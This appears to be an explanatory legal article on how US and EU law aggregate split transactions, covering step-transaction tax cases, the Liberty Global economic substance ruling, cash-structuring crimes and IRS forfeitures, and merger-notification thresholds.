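On a strict reading, the binding commitment test was not met, because the owners had never promised to sell. They bore a real risk until they sold, as the share price fell from $60 to $52 before recovering to more than $71. The end result test was easily met, since the owners had wanted cash throughout the negotiations. The Tax Court had ruled for the IRS, reasoning under the interdependence test that the owners had no legal duty to sell. The Seventh Circuit reversed, holding that the steps were interdependent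 because the owners would never have agreed to the merger without a guarantee that they could sell the stock.

The Seventh Circuit also found a binding commitment, reasoning that a prompt sale was extremely likely. As Grossberg notes, the court accepted a high probability in place of a legal duty, which made the binding-commitment test hard to distinguish from the interdependence test.

Five years later, the Tax Court reached the opposite result on a similar deal in *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987). The Penrod family exchanged its McDonald's restaurants for McDonald's stock in 1975 and sold most of the stock about eight months later. This time the IRS wanted to combine the steps so the family would owe tax on the exchange. The court found that the Penrods had meant to keep the stock and had later changed their minds. The steps therefore did not meet the end result test, and they did not meet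 the interdependence test because the exchange made sense without a later sale.

The two deals looked much alike, but the sellers had different intentions when they signed. A court has to reconstruct such intentions years later from letters, negotiations and the testimony of people with money at stake. The *Penrod* court acknowledged the argument that the end result test makes tax planning less certain because it depends on intent, but valued the test for its flexibility.

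### Gifts just under $10,000

Gift tax law exempts gifts up to a set amount per recipient each year, so a donor who splits a gift among more recipients can claim more exemptions. The amount was $10,000 at the time of the gifts in the Tenth Circuit's *Heyen v. United States* (1991).

Jennie Owen wanted to give her stock in two banks to her family without paying gift tax. She transferred blocks worth slightly less than $10,000 each to 29 people outside the family. Twenty-seven of them signed their certificates in blank, and the stock soon went to her family. Some had agreed to this beforehand, while others thought they were only helping with a stock transfer and did not know they had received a gift.

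Suppose the 27 blocks were worth $9,900 each, or $267,300 in total, and ended up with five relatives. If Owen had given the stock to the relatives directly, the exemptions would have covered only $50,000, leaving $217,300 subject to the tax. Sending it through 27 other people would have raised the exemptions to $270,000, enough to cover everything.

The IRS assessed $57,672 in gift tax and added a fraud penalty of half that amount. A jury sided with the government, and the Tenth Circuit affirmed, holding that Owen had made indirect gifts to her family and had used the other recipients only to create exemptions. The trial court removed the transfers to the two people who kept their stock from the tax bill because those were real gifts, but the transfers to the other 27 remained taxable.

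The court relied on the general principle that substance prevails over form and applied none of the three tests. The end result test would probably have led to the same outcome, because Owen's plan was clear. A strict binding commitment test might not have, since two recipients kept the stock and nobody made them return it.

In *Schultz v. United States* (1974), two brothers each gave stock in the family steel company to his own three children and his brother's three. Each claimed six exemptions of $3,000 a year instead of three. The IRS disallowed the exemptions for nieces and nephews, and the courts agreed that each brother had in effect made larger gifts to his own children.

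Courts have also used the step-transaction doctrine by name in gift cases. In a 2010 Tax Court case, a donor named Pierre had given 9.5% of a company to each of two trusts and sold each of them another 40.5%, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The court joined each gift with the matching sale and valued them as one 50% interest. It said, in a passage that Bessemer Trust reproduces, that joining is appropriate when the only reason for dividing a transaction was to avoid gift tax. Because this test depends on purpose, a donor with another good reason for dividing the transfer would have a better case.

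### A rule against a series of buybacks

Congress has written a similar rule into section 302(b)(2) of the tax code, which covers companies that buy back their own shares. A shareholder prefers to have the payment taxed as a sale, because a sale is taxed only on the gain, while a dividend may be taxed in full. The section guarantees sale treatment if, after the buyback, the shareholder holds less than 50% of the votes and less than 80% of the percentage held before.

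A shareholder could meet these limits for a few days and then have the company buy out someone else, which would raise the first shareholder's percentage again. The section therefore excludes any buyback under a plan whose "purpose or effect" is a series of buybacks that together would fail the limits.

The IRS applied this clause in Revenue Ruling 85-14 (1985). A majority shareholder, who held 1,466 of a company's 2,031 shares (72.2%), learned that a colleague would resign on March 22 and that the company would then buy the colleague's 210 shares. On March 15 the company bought 902 of the majority shareholder's shares, which reduced that stake to 49.96%. The colleague resigned a week later, and the company's purchase of the colleague's shares raised the stake to 61.4%. The IRS counted the two buybacks together, and the combined reduction was too small to qualify.

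The colleague had no part in the scheme, but the IRS ruled that one shareholder's plan was enough. The words "or effect" also mean that the government does not have to prove that anyone wanted to avoid tax, although it still has to find a plan. Congress did not require a plan in section 382, which adds up changes in a company's ownership over three years.

### Steps that never happened

A broad reading of the end result test would treat almost everything a business does in stages as a single transaction. Courts have avoided this mainly by respecting steps with real consequences and by refusing to tax people on transactions they never carried out.

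Two Supreme Court cases show when a sale by shareholders is taxed as a sale by their company. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a company owned by a married couple had orally agreed to sell its only asset, an apartment building, when its lawyer noticed the large tax it would owe. The company transferred the building to the couple, who sold it to the same buyers and counted the $1,000 the buyers had already paid the company toward the price. The Court treated the company as the seller. But in *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950), the company had refused to sell its equipment. Its shareholders received the equipment when the company wound up, then sold it themselves. The Court treated the shareholders as the sellers because they really had made the sale, even though they had arranged it this way to save tax.

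In *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988), Mobil wanted Esmark's oil business. It bought more than half of Esmark's shares from the public, then traded them to Esmark for the oil subsidiary. Under the law at the time, this exchange saved Esmark the tax on a direct sale. The IRS argued that Esmark had in substance sold the subsidiary to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares.

The Tax Court rejected this account, although everyone agreed there was an overall plan. Mobil had really bought the shares from the public shareholders and owned them. The IRS was proposing to replace two real steps with two imaginary ones, rather than skip a pointless step. According to The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021), courts are generally reluctant to invent steps or change their order, and the government needs an alternative account that explains all the results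 of the transaction.

This limit fits the earlier cases well. Removing Gregory's short-lived company, or the 27 people who handed back Owen's stock, leaves a simpler transaction with the same result. The Esmark deal had no step that could be removed this way.

However, a business reason for one step does not always keep a court from combining the steps. In *True v. United States* (1999), which Grossberg describes, an oil company owned by the True family bought ranch land and exchanged it for oil leases held by a family partnership. The partnership had already deducted the full cost of the leases. The land then passed through the family to its ranching business, while the oil company claimed the land's cost as the cost of the leases and began deducting it. The family argued that the oil company had bought the land because it had more cash. The Tenth Circuit still combined the steps because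 the family admitted it had intended the land for the ranching business from the beginning.

### One family, two readings of the tests

In *Linton v. United States* (2011), the Ninth Circuit applied all three tests to the same facts as the district court and disagreed with it on every one. William and Stacy Linton placed cash, securities and land in a limited liability company and gave interests in the company to trusts for their four children. The interests carried no control and were hard to sell, so the Lintons valued them at roughly half the worth of the underlying assets and paid gift tax on the lower figure.

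That valuation worked only if the Lintons had funded the company before making the gifts. If they gave the interests away first and added the assets later, they had in effect given the children the assets at full value. The couple signed the papers at one meeting on January 22, 2003, but left the gift documents undated. Their lawyer later filled in January 22, then testified that the correct date was January 31.

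The district court found that the gifts came no later than the funding. It added that the Lintons would lose even if they were right about the order, because the two steps were one transaction under any of the three tests. They had not decided to delay the gifts, and the assets had faced no real economic risk between the two steps.

The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the Lintons intended to give their children interests in a company without control of it, so joining the steps would still produce a gift of those interests. It also held that the steps were not interdependent, because people have ordinary reasons to put assets into a company whether or not a gift follows. The court considered the binding commitment test irrelevant because that test applies only to transactions that span several years. It sent the case back to establish when the gifts took effect.

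The disagreement over the end result test exposes a basic weakness, which is that the outcome depends on how a court describes the result. Two descriptions fit the facts here. The Lintons win if the aim was to give the children company interests, but the government has a much stronger case if the aim was to pass them the assets at half the taxable value.

The Ninth Circuit doubted that courts need the three tests once they have established the order and timing of the steps. In its view, a waiting period during which the assets could gain or lose value makes a gift a separate event. This gives families a clearer rule, but one that is easy to satisfy. The government did not argue that nine days was too short, even though some of the property was cash, which hardly changes in value.

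### Two tests instead of three

Grossberg proposes replacing the three tests with two objective ones. For deals between unrelated parties, courts would borrow a test from contract law and ask whether a reasonable outsider would conclude from the parties' documents and conduct that they intended the steps as one transaction. For example, the contract for the second step might be written as if the first had already happened, or the same parties might have followed the same sequence before.

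Related parties need a different test because a family can rely on an unwritten understanding. A court would ask whether each step had a sound economic reason of its own, judged by whether unrelated businesses in the same position would have structured the deal similarly. Grossberg would also apply this test to unrelated parties when one of them pays little or no tax and so has no reason to resist an artificial arrangement.

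The proposal would make secret intentions less important, but courts would still have to guess what a reasonable business would do when the parties are related. Grossberg criticizes the interdependence test for requiring the same kind of prediction, which judges and juries may lack the expertise to make, but accepts it for related parties because they can easily create companies and payments that exist only on paper.

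The current law may also be more predictable than its wording suggests. Joshua Blank and Nancy Staudt studied every Supreme Court case since 1909 in which the government alleged a corporate tax sham. Grossberg reports that they found regular patterns in the Court's decisions, and that most depended on a few facts, including the use of several steps and the involvement of third parties. Those cases are a small and unusual part of tax disputes, so the finding may not hold for an ordinary audit.

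### Liberty Global and economic substance

The most prominent recent case on a multistep tax plan was decided under a related doctrine, economic substance. Courts use the step-transaction doctrine to determine which steps to treat as one transaction, and the economic substance doctrine to determine whether a transaction, once identified, did anything meaningful apart from reducing tax. Under section 7701(o) of the tax code, which Congress added in 2010, a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. If it fails either requirement, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit.

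Courts sometimes apply both the step-transaction and economic substance doctrines, first joining the steps and then examining the result. A plan can fail one doctrine and survive the other. The True family's land did end up in the ranching business, so the arrangement had a real outcome, but the court could still tax it as a more direct transfer. Economic substance also carries a greater risk for taxpayers because, according to the law firm Proskauer, the IRS can impose penalties of 20% or 40% that a taxpayer cannot avoid by showing reasonable cause.

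In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit considered Project Soy, a plan that the telecommunications company Liberty Global carried out over four days in December 2018. Through subsidiaries, Liberty Global owned most of a Belgian holding company, which owned an operating business, Telenet Group. Liberty Global wanted to sell the holding company to its British parent without paying American tax on the gain.

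The first three steps created earnings on paper. Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave the holding company a claim against it. The holding company then bought a financing subsidiary from Telenet Group for $4, which made the holding company the owner, for tax purposes, of the subsidiary's loans to Telenet Group. Next, Telenet Group changed its legal form, so American tax law had to treat it as a separate corporation instead of a division of the holding company. This change turned the claim and the loans into taxable earnings, which the district court put at $4.8 billion in total.

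In the fourth step, a Liberty Global subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The tax code treated that gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the company's earnings, and allowed Liberty Global to deduct it. Normally the new earnings would have been taxed. But because of a gap in the 2017 tax law, this tax applied only if an American owner still held the company on the last day of its tax year. The sale took place on December 28. Liberty Global claimed a $2.4 billion deduction and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

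Liberty Global conceded that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial purpose other than saving tax, and that it would probably not have taken them without the sale in view. It argued instead that the doctrine was not relevant to these transactions, because they complied with the tax code and included ordinary business choices such as a company's legal form.

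On April 21, 2026, the Tenth Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Murphy's majority opinion treated all of Project Soy as the transaction, citing the statute's definition, which includes "a series of transactions". It held that a series designed to exploit a gap in the law does not become an ordinary business transaction just because some of its parts would be ordinary on their own. Otherwise, tax advisers could protect any scheme by adding a few routine steps. The ruling left in place the district court's remedy of disregarding the first three steps and taxing the gain from the fourth.

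Judge Eid dissented, arguing that a court must first decide whether the doctrine is relevant. In Eid's view, it is relevant only when the tax rule in question depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. Deciding this requires looking at each step separately. The code lets companies choose their legal form and when to sell, so neither choice needs a business purpose. Eid also pointed out that the government would have taxed the supposedly artificial earnings if Liberty Global had waited until December 31 to sell.

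This last point is a good argument against calling the earnings fake, but it does less to justify the deduction. Liberty Global created the earnings only to support that deduction and timed the sale so that the earnings would escape tax. Eid's concern about predictability is stronger. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend, but people can reasonably disagree about what Congress intended. Davis Polk, another law firm, complained that the decision gives no meaningful guidance.

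The government also argued that Liberty Global should lose under the step-transaction doctrine, but neither the district court nor the appeals court ruled on that argument. The admission that the early steps depended on the sale would have helped the government show interdependence. The government would still have had to show what the steps amounted to when combined, and *Esmark* would have been the obvious precedent for Liberty Global.

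Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case in June 2026, arguing that the ruling would confuse taxpayers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026). Business and taxpayer groups supported the request. The Tenth Circuit refused on August 17, though three of its judges voted for rehearing. In a second dissent, Eid cited *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), in which the Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the statute's two requirements.

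## Splitting on purpose: the law against structuring cash transactions

Dividing a cash deposit is a crime if the purpose is to keep a bank from reporting it. The offender can go to prison for up to five years, even if the money was honestly earned and no tax is due on it. Purpose also matters in some tax cases, but a taxpayer who loses a step-transaction case usually owes the tax and perhaps a penalty.

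The reporting duty falls on financial institutions, not on their customers. A bank, casino or money-transfer business sends the Treasury a currency transaction report identifying the person who handled the cash and anyone that person was acting for. Being named in a report is not an accusation, and according to GAO, the businesses named most often are grocery and convenience stores, restaurants and gas stations.

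Two rules keep people from getting around this duty by splitting transactions. The same-day aggregation rule described earlier applies whatever the customer's reasons. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to divide transactions, over any number of days and at any number of banks, in order to prevent a report.

### What a bank has to add up

The Treasury's *Aggregation* regulation, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. Cash received at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day.

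When several people handle the cash, it may be unclear whether the institution knows that the transactions are connected. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, once considered a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer company and then $7,000 to another agent, both times to wire to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, and its knowledge was what mattered.

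It can also be unclear who counts as one person. FinCEN considered the case of a Mr. Smith, the main owner of three businesses, who paid all their employees from one account and moved money between the businesses' accounts to cover shortfalls. FinCEN normally presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, but businesses that share money this freely may count as one.

The aggregation rule leaves two obvious gaps, because a customer can come back the next day or walk to another bank.

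### What a customer may not do

Section 5324, titled *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers both gaps. The Treasury's definition of structuring, reproduced by the compliance site QuickCEN, includes cash transactions of any size, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if their purpose is to evade the report. Structuring can therefore occur even if no bank receives more than $10,000 in a day.

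The table applies both rules to deposits by one person in March 2026.

| Cash deposits | Must a bank file a currency transaction report? | Is it structuring if the aim was to avoid a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 2: $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another branch of the same bank | Yes, if the bank knows that both are from the same person | Yes, although the attempt failed |
| Monday, March 2: $9,900. Tuesday, March 3: $9,900 at the same bank | No | Yes |
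| Monday, March 2: $6,000 at one bank and $6,000 at another | No | Yes |
| Saturday, March 7: $6,000. Monday, March 9: $6,000 at the same bank | Yes, because both count as Monday's | Yes, although the attempt failed |
| Monday to Thursday, March 2 to 5: $500 a day | No | No, because a single deposit of $2,000 would not need a report |

None of these deposits is a crime unless it is made to avoid a report. FinCEN gives the example of $9,900 deposits made on different days, which a bank does not add together but which can still be structuring. A bank that suspects a customer is splitting cash to avoid a report must file a suspicious activity report. This may damage the customer more than the routine report would have, because it describes conduct that may be criminal.

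The rule for carrying cash across the border combines the two approaches. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), travelers must report cash totaling more than $10,000 if they carry it on one calendar day, or on any number of days if they spread it out to evade the report. At a bank, the period for adding up amounts is always one business day, whatever the customer's purpose.

### How prosecutors prove purpose

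Before 1986, courts disagreed about whether a customer who split transactions broke the law, because only the bank had a duty to report. One appeals court allowed the prosecution of a man who turned about $185,200 into about 21 cashier's checks of less than $10,000 each, partly under false names. Others threw out similar cases. Congress passed section 5324 in October 1986 in response to drug traffickers who laundered money this way, according to *Structuring*, from the U.S. Department of Justice.

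The government must prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, lists these elements. The maximum sentence rises from five to ten years if the defendant was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

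TIGTA's audit examined documents from 235 cases in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had taken money for suspected structuring. As evidence, investigators listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of the cases and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. Both patterns are also common in honest businesses that bank their takings regularly. In 29% of the cases, some transactions exceeded $10,000, which suggests that the customer was not always worried about reports.

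Investigators had interviewed bank employees in 40% of the cases. A teller might remember, for example, a customer who took back part of a deposit after learning that it would require a report. This is much better evidence than a pattern of amounts, because it shows the customer reducing a deposit in response to the reporting requirement.

### Ratzlaf and the meaning of "willfully"

Waldemar Ratzlaf, the defendant in the Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), behaved much like that customer. In October 1988 he ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino explained that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without reporting it. It provided a limousine and an employee to take Ratzlaf to nearby banks.

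The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each at different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two checks, but canceled when they learned that this would require a report.

Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid reports but denied knowing that this was illegal. At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to people "willfully violating" the law. The Court held, five to four, that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. The majority reasoned that "willfully" had to add a further requirement, because the ban already required a purpose to evade.

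The majority also denied that structuring is always sinister. A business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might structure deposits because they fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. In 1873 the Court had approved of avoiding a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more by writing two checks for $10. Many people also made a tax-free gift of $10,000 on December 31 and another the next day.

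The dissenters answered that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, and that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions. They also rejected the comparison with tax law, which has many thresholds that people are accepted to use to pay less. Splitting a deposit, they said, deprives the government of all the information that the report was meant to provide. This is a good answer to the gift example, but a weaker one to the example of the person afraid of burglars, whose reason for splitting deposits has nothing to do with the government.

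After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that the defendants knew about the ban. People already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring in September 1994, eight months after the ruling. Prosecutors still have to prove that a defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew evasion was a crime.

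Customers often learn that banks must report large cash transactions without learning that splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. The Treasury proposed that banks tell cash customers that structuring is illegal, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. Bank and credit union staff told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details for a report cancel the transaction or break it up. Those who break it up may be committing a felony, and the bank must report them for it.

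### Why honest money is not a defense

Section 5324 applies whether or not the money came from crime. One reason is that investigators use cash reports partly to find out where money came from. If prosecutors had to prove a criminal source before they could punish splitting, the ban would protect the reports mainly in cases where investigators already knew the source.

The objection is that the reports exist to detect crime, so if the money was legally earned, the missing report would probably have gone unread and the punishment is out of proportion to the loss. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) leaned toward this view and noted that the IRS manual describes forfeiture as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises.

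Since 1994, the crime has depended on whether the customer meant to prevent a report. A harmless reason for wanting to prevent one is not a clear defense, but courts have left some room for sympathetic cases. In a 1992 forfeiture case that the *Ratzlaf* majority cited, a man had deposited a cash gift in several steps to avoid reports. The gift came from an eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house. An appeals court held that a jury could accept his explanation that he wanted to protect her privacy and feared burglars.

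### The seizures

The government can also take any money involved in structuring. In civil forfeiture it brings the case against the money, so it does not have to charge the owner with a crime. It needs probable cause to seize the money and must then show that a violation more likely than not occurred, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

In 2013 the IRS seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, without charging her with a crime. Hinders told the New York Times in 2014 that her mother had advised her to keep deposits below $10,000 to save the bank paperwork. Prosecutors dropped the case that December, after the publicity. The case was unpopular, and it was also hard to decide under the statute, because someone who keeps deposits small to spare the bank a form arguably does intend to prevent the report.

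TIGTA's audit found many cases like Hinders's. The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized assets in civil cases, mainly for structuring, in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. They could classify the source of the money in 278. In 252 of these, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for another crime. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million.

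The 91% may overstate how many owners were entirely honest. The auditors relied on what investigators had recorded, and they found evidence of a civil tax audit in only five of the sampled cases, so some owners may have been hiding income that nobody looked for.

In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below $10,000. In 39 interviews, owners said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government. But agents advised owners of their rights, such as the right to remain silent, in only five interviews, and often did not mention until the end that they had already seized the money.

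The IRS's worst failure was its handling of possible innocent explanations. Agents conducted 92% of the interviews after the seizure, so judges usually approved seizures without hearing from the owner. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable business explanation, such as buying stock with cash or complying with an insurance limit, but in 43 of them TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. In practice, the IRS often inferred purpose from a pattern of deposits and left the owner to disprove it.

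Few owners tried, and only one in the sample took the case to a judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 cases, the settlement included an agreement not to prosecute. The results also had little to do with guilt. A car dealership that denied structuring lost all of the roughly $262,000 that agents had seized, while a gun dealer who had apparently structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit got back $450,000 of the $500,000 seized. Police forces and other agencies that helped with a case could request up to 80% of the proceeds, which gave them a financial reason to take part.

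### The limits since 2014

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back.

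The IRS accepted most of TIGTA's recommendations but said it had followed the law. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, Richard Weber, the agency's head of criminal investigation, wrote that the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. Weber was right about the statute, so an internal policy gave owners weak protection, since a later IRS chief could reverse it.

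Days after the audit, members of both parties reintroduced a bill to limit these forfeitures, according to Money Laundering News (2017). Congress adopted the bill's main idea in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to notify owners within 30 days, and an owner can then demand a prompt court hearing.

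The 2019 act restricts seizures by the IRS but leaves the crime of structuring unchanged. Prosecutors can still charge a person who structures legally earned money, as they did in nine of the cases that TIGTA sampled. Congress kept the purpose test for conviction but added a requirement of other wrongdoing for IRS seizures, the remedy the agency had found easiest to misuse.

### A shopkeeper with an insurance limit

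Suppose a shopkeeper takes in $27,000 a week in cash and has insurance that covers up to $9,000 on each trip to the bank. The shopkeeper deposits $9,000 every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The bank files no currency transaction reports, because no day's total exceeds $10,000.

A drug dealer with the same weekly income could make identical deposits. The shopkeeper is innocent because the insurance limit explains the amounts, which would be the same if cash reports did not exist. The Senate committee behind the 1986 law expected this result. It explained that buying two $9,000 checks to prevent a report would be illegal, but buying them for any other reason would not.

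The test gives the right answer here, but only after someone looks at the insurance policy. An investigator could also check whether the deposits changed when the policy did or when the shopkeeper first heard about the reports. If the shopkeeper had deposited $12,000 at a time until a teller mentioned the reports, and bought the policy afterward, the insurance would be a much weaker explanation.

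Cases with mixed motives are harder to decide. The shopkeeper may have chosen the policy for its price and also been pleased to avoid the paperwork. The statute does not specify whether evasion must be the only purpose. A sensible test is whether the shopkeeper would have made the same deposits without the reporting rule, but even the shopkeeper may not know.

An automatic rule with a longer look-back window would avoid these problems. If banks added up cash over a week, they would report the shopkeeper's $27,000 and nobody would have to investigate motives. But they would also file many more reports on ordinary shops.

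### Suspicion at the bank

Banks make most of the decisions about whether a customer split transactions on purpose, long before a case reaches a prosecutor. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO. Many banks believed that regulators expected a report whenever a customer's smaller transactions added up to more than $10,000 in a day, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Restaurants and small businesses may have lost their accounts as these reports accumulated.

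On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A bank must file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rules. Banks also no longer have to document a decision not to file, a task that WilmerHale blames for a lot of defensive paperwork.

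This brings banks' practice closer to the legal definition of the crime. It may also cause banks to miss some real structuring, because the amounts and dates are often their only evidence.

### How useful the reports are

The case for punishing people who prevent a report depends partly on how useful the reports are. Institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in 2023. GAO combined data from FinCEN's portal and agencies' own systems and found that in fiscal year 2023, law enforcement accessed less than 3% of the reports from the previous ten years. The figure is imprecise because some systems record access when a report merely loads on a page, while portal users can read search results without leaving a record. From 2020 to 2022, the IRS's criminal investigation branch traced an average of about 35 cases a year to these reports.

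In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies considered currency transaction reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. But about 90% estimated that they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% estimated that this would have been similarly efficient.

Currency transaction reports are valuable partly because of how criminals act to avoid them. Officials told GAO that criminals who try to stay below $10,000 risk detection through suspicious activity reports. The threshold can therefore help catch someone even if no bank ever files a currency transaction report on them. This supports keeping a threshold and a ban on structuring, but it does not establish that $10,000 is the right figure.

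Despite the complaints about very large reports, law enforcement accessed 52.4% of reports naming more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of those naming one to five. The difference may only mean that a longer list of names matches more searches, and some officials complained of false matches. Two banks suggested adding up transactions only by the person who benefits, usually the account holder, and ignoring who carries the cash. Banks would then not have to collect details about couriers and employees, but the change would hide a courier who makes deposits for several people. GAO recommended simpler and clearer aggregation rules, and FinCEN agreed.

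### A threshold that varies by place

Along part of the Mexican border, the reporting threshold for some businesses is much lower. An order in effect from September 3, 2026 until March 1, 2027 requires certain money-transfer and similar businesses in eight counties in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). A court injunction exempts some Texas businesses.

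Section 5324 also covers reports that such orders require. A person who divides $2,400 into three transfers of $800 to avoid a report may commit a crime at a covered business in El Paso, but not in Chicago, where no report would be due on $2,400. Customers are guilty of evading the local rule only if they know about it, and that knowledge may be hard to prove when the threshold varies by ZIP code and changes from one order to the next.

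Congress may raise the general threshold. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), which a House committee approved in March 2026, would increase it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) would do the same while preserving the Treasury's power to set lower limits in particular areas. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director for an increase, which the Treasury was already considering (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

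GAO calculated that raising the threshold even to $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of the reports filed in fiscal year 2023. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought that an increase would harm their work. Homeland Security investigators worried that it would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the threshold. A higher threshold would free the shopkeeper from suspicion, but it would put a larger shop that banks $29,000 at a time under the same suspicion.

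### Linked transactions in the European Union

European law relies less on the customer's purpose. Under a 2015 directive, banks and certain other businesses must check a customer's identity before an occasional transaction of €15,000 or more, whether made in one operation or several that "appear to be linked". A 2024 regulation lowers the figure to €10,000 from July 2027. It also bans cash payments above €10,000 to businesses for goods or services, counting linked payments together. Transactions are linked if they share a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant features, over a certain period.

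For example, a traveler might exchange €6,000 on Monday and €6,000 on Tuesday for the same trip. Under the new figure, a currency dealer who sees the link must treat the two exchanges as one of €12,000 and check the traveler's identity, regardless of why the traveler came twice. An American bank would not add up similar transactions made on different days, and whether they were a crime would depend on the traveler's reason for making them separately.

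The European test is vaguer than the American one-day rule, because a business has to judge which transactions look related and how far back to search. Mistakes also do less harm, since a customer wrongly suspected of splitting transactions has to show identification but does not lose a bank account to forfeiture.

American law takes a similar approach to shops and dealers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business must add up cash installments on a single sale or on related sales, and report them if the total exceeds $10,000. A car dealer who receives $6,000 in cash in March and another $6,000 in April for the same car has to report the $12,000. The dealer can easily tell that the payments are related because both are for one car, while a bank that receives the same amounts as deposits may not know what connects them.

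## One buyer, several purchases: aggregation in merger notification

American merger law adds up a buyer's purchases in two ways. Detailed rules automatically count some of the buyer's earlier purchases, and a general rule covers deals that companies arrange to avoid filing.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the buyer and seller in a large acquisition must both notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The minimum threshold, now $133.9 million, applies to the buyer's total holdings after the deal, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). A buyer that already owns part of a company may therefore have to file before making a very small purchase.

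Deals worth more than $535.5 million require a filing regardless of the companies' size, according to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*. Smaller deals above the minimum threshold require one only if the companies are also large enough, which usually means one has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other at least $267.8 million.

### Who counts as the buyer

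The act applies to a "person", which means an ultimate parent and everything it controls. A parent generally controls a company if it holds at least half of the voting shares or can appoint at least half of the directors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, someone who controls two otherwise separate companies forms a single person with both. A buyer therefore can't get under the notification threshold by dividing a purchase among its subsidiaries.

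The rules also count purchases through an agent. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a joint venture that two companies own equally belongs to both, so both are buyers if it buys a third company.

The 50% line is itself a threshold, and it leaves a gap. An investment fund that nobody controls is its own ultimate parent, even if the same manager runs several others. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*, issued in March 2026, the two agencies asked how often investors use different vehicles to take significant stakes in the same company.

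### Adding up shares, assets and subsidiaries

Voting shares the buyer already holds count at their current value, however long ago it acquired them. Suppose a company called Alder bought $80 million of voting shares in Birch, a listed company, in 2023, and they are now worth $100 million. Buying another $40 million would bring Alder's total to $140 million, so it must file before buying. If the old shares had fallen to $60 million, the total would be $100 million and Alder would not have to file.

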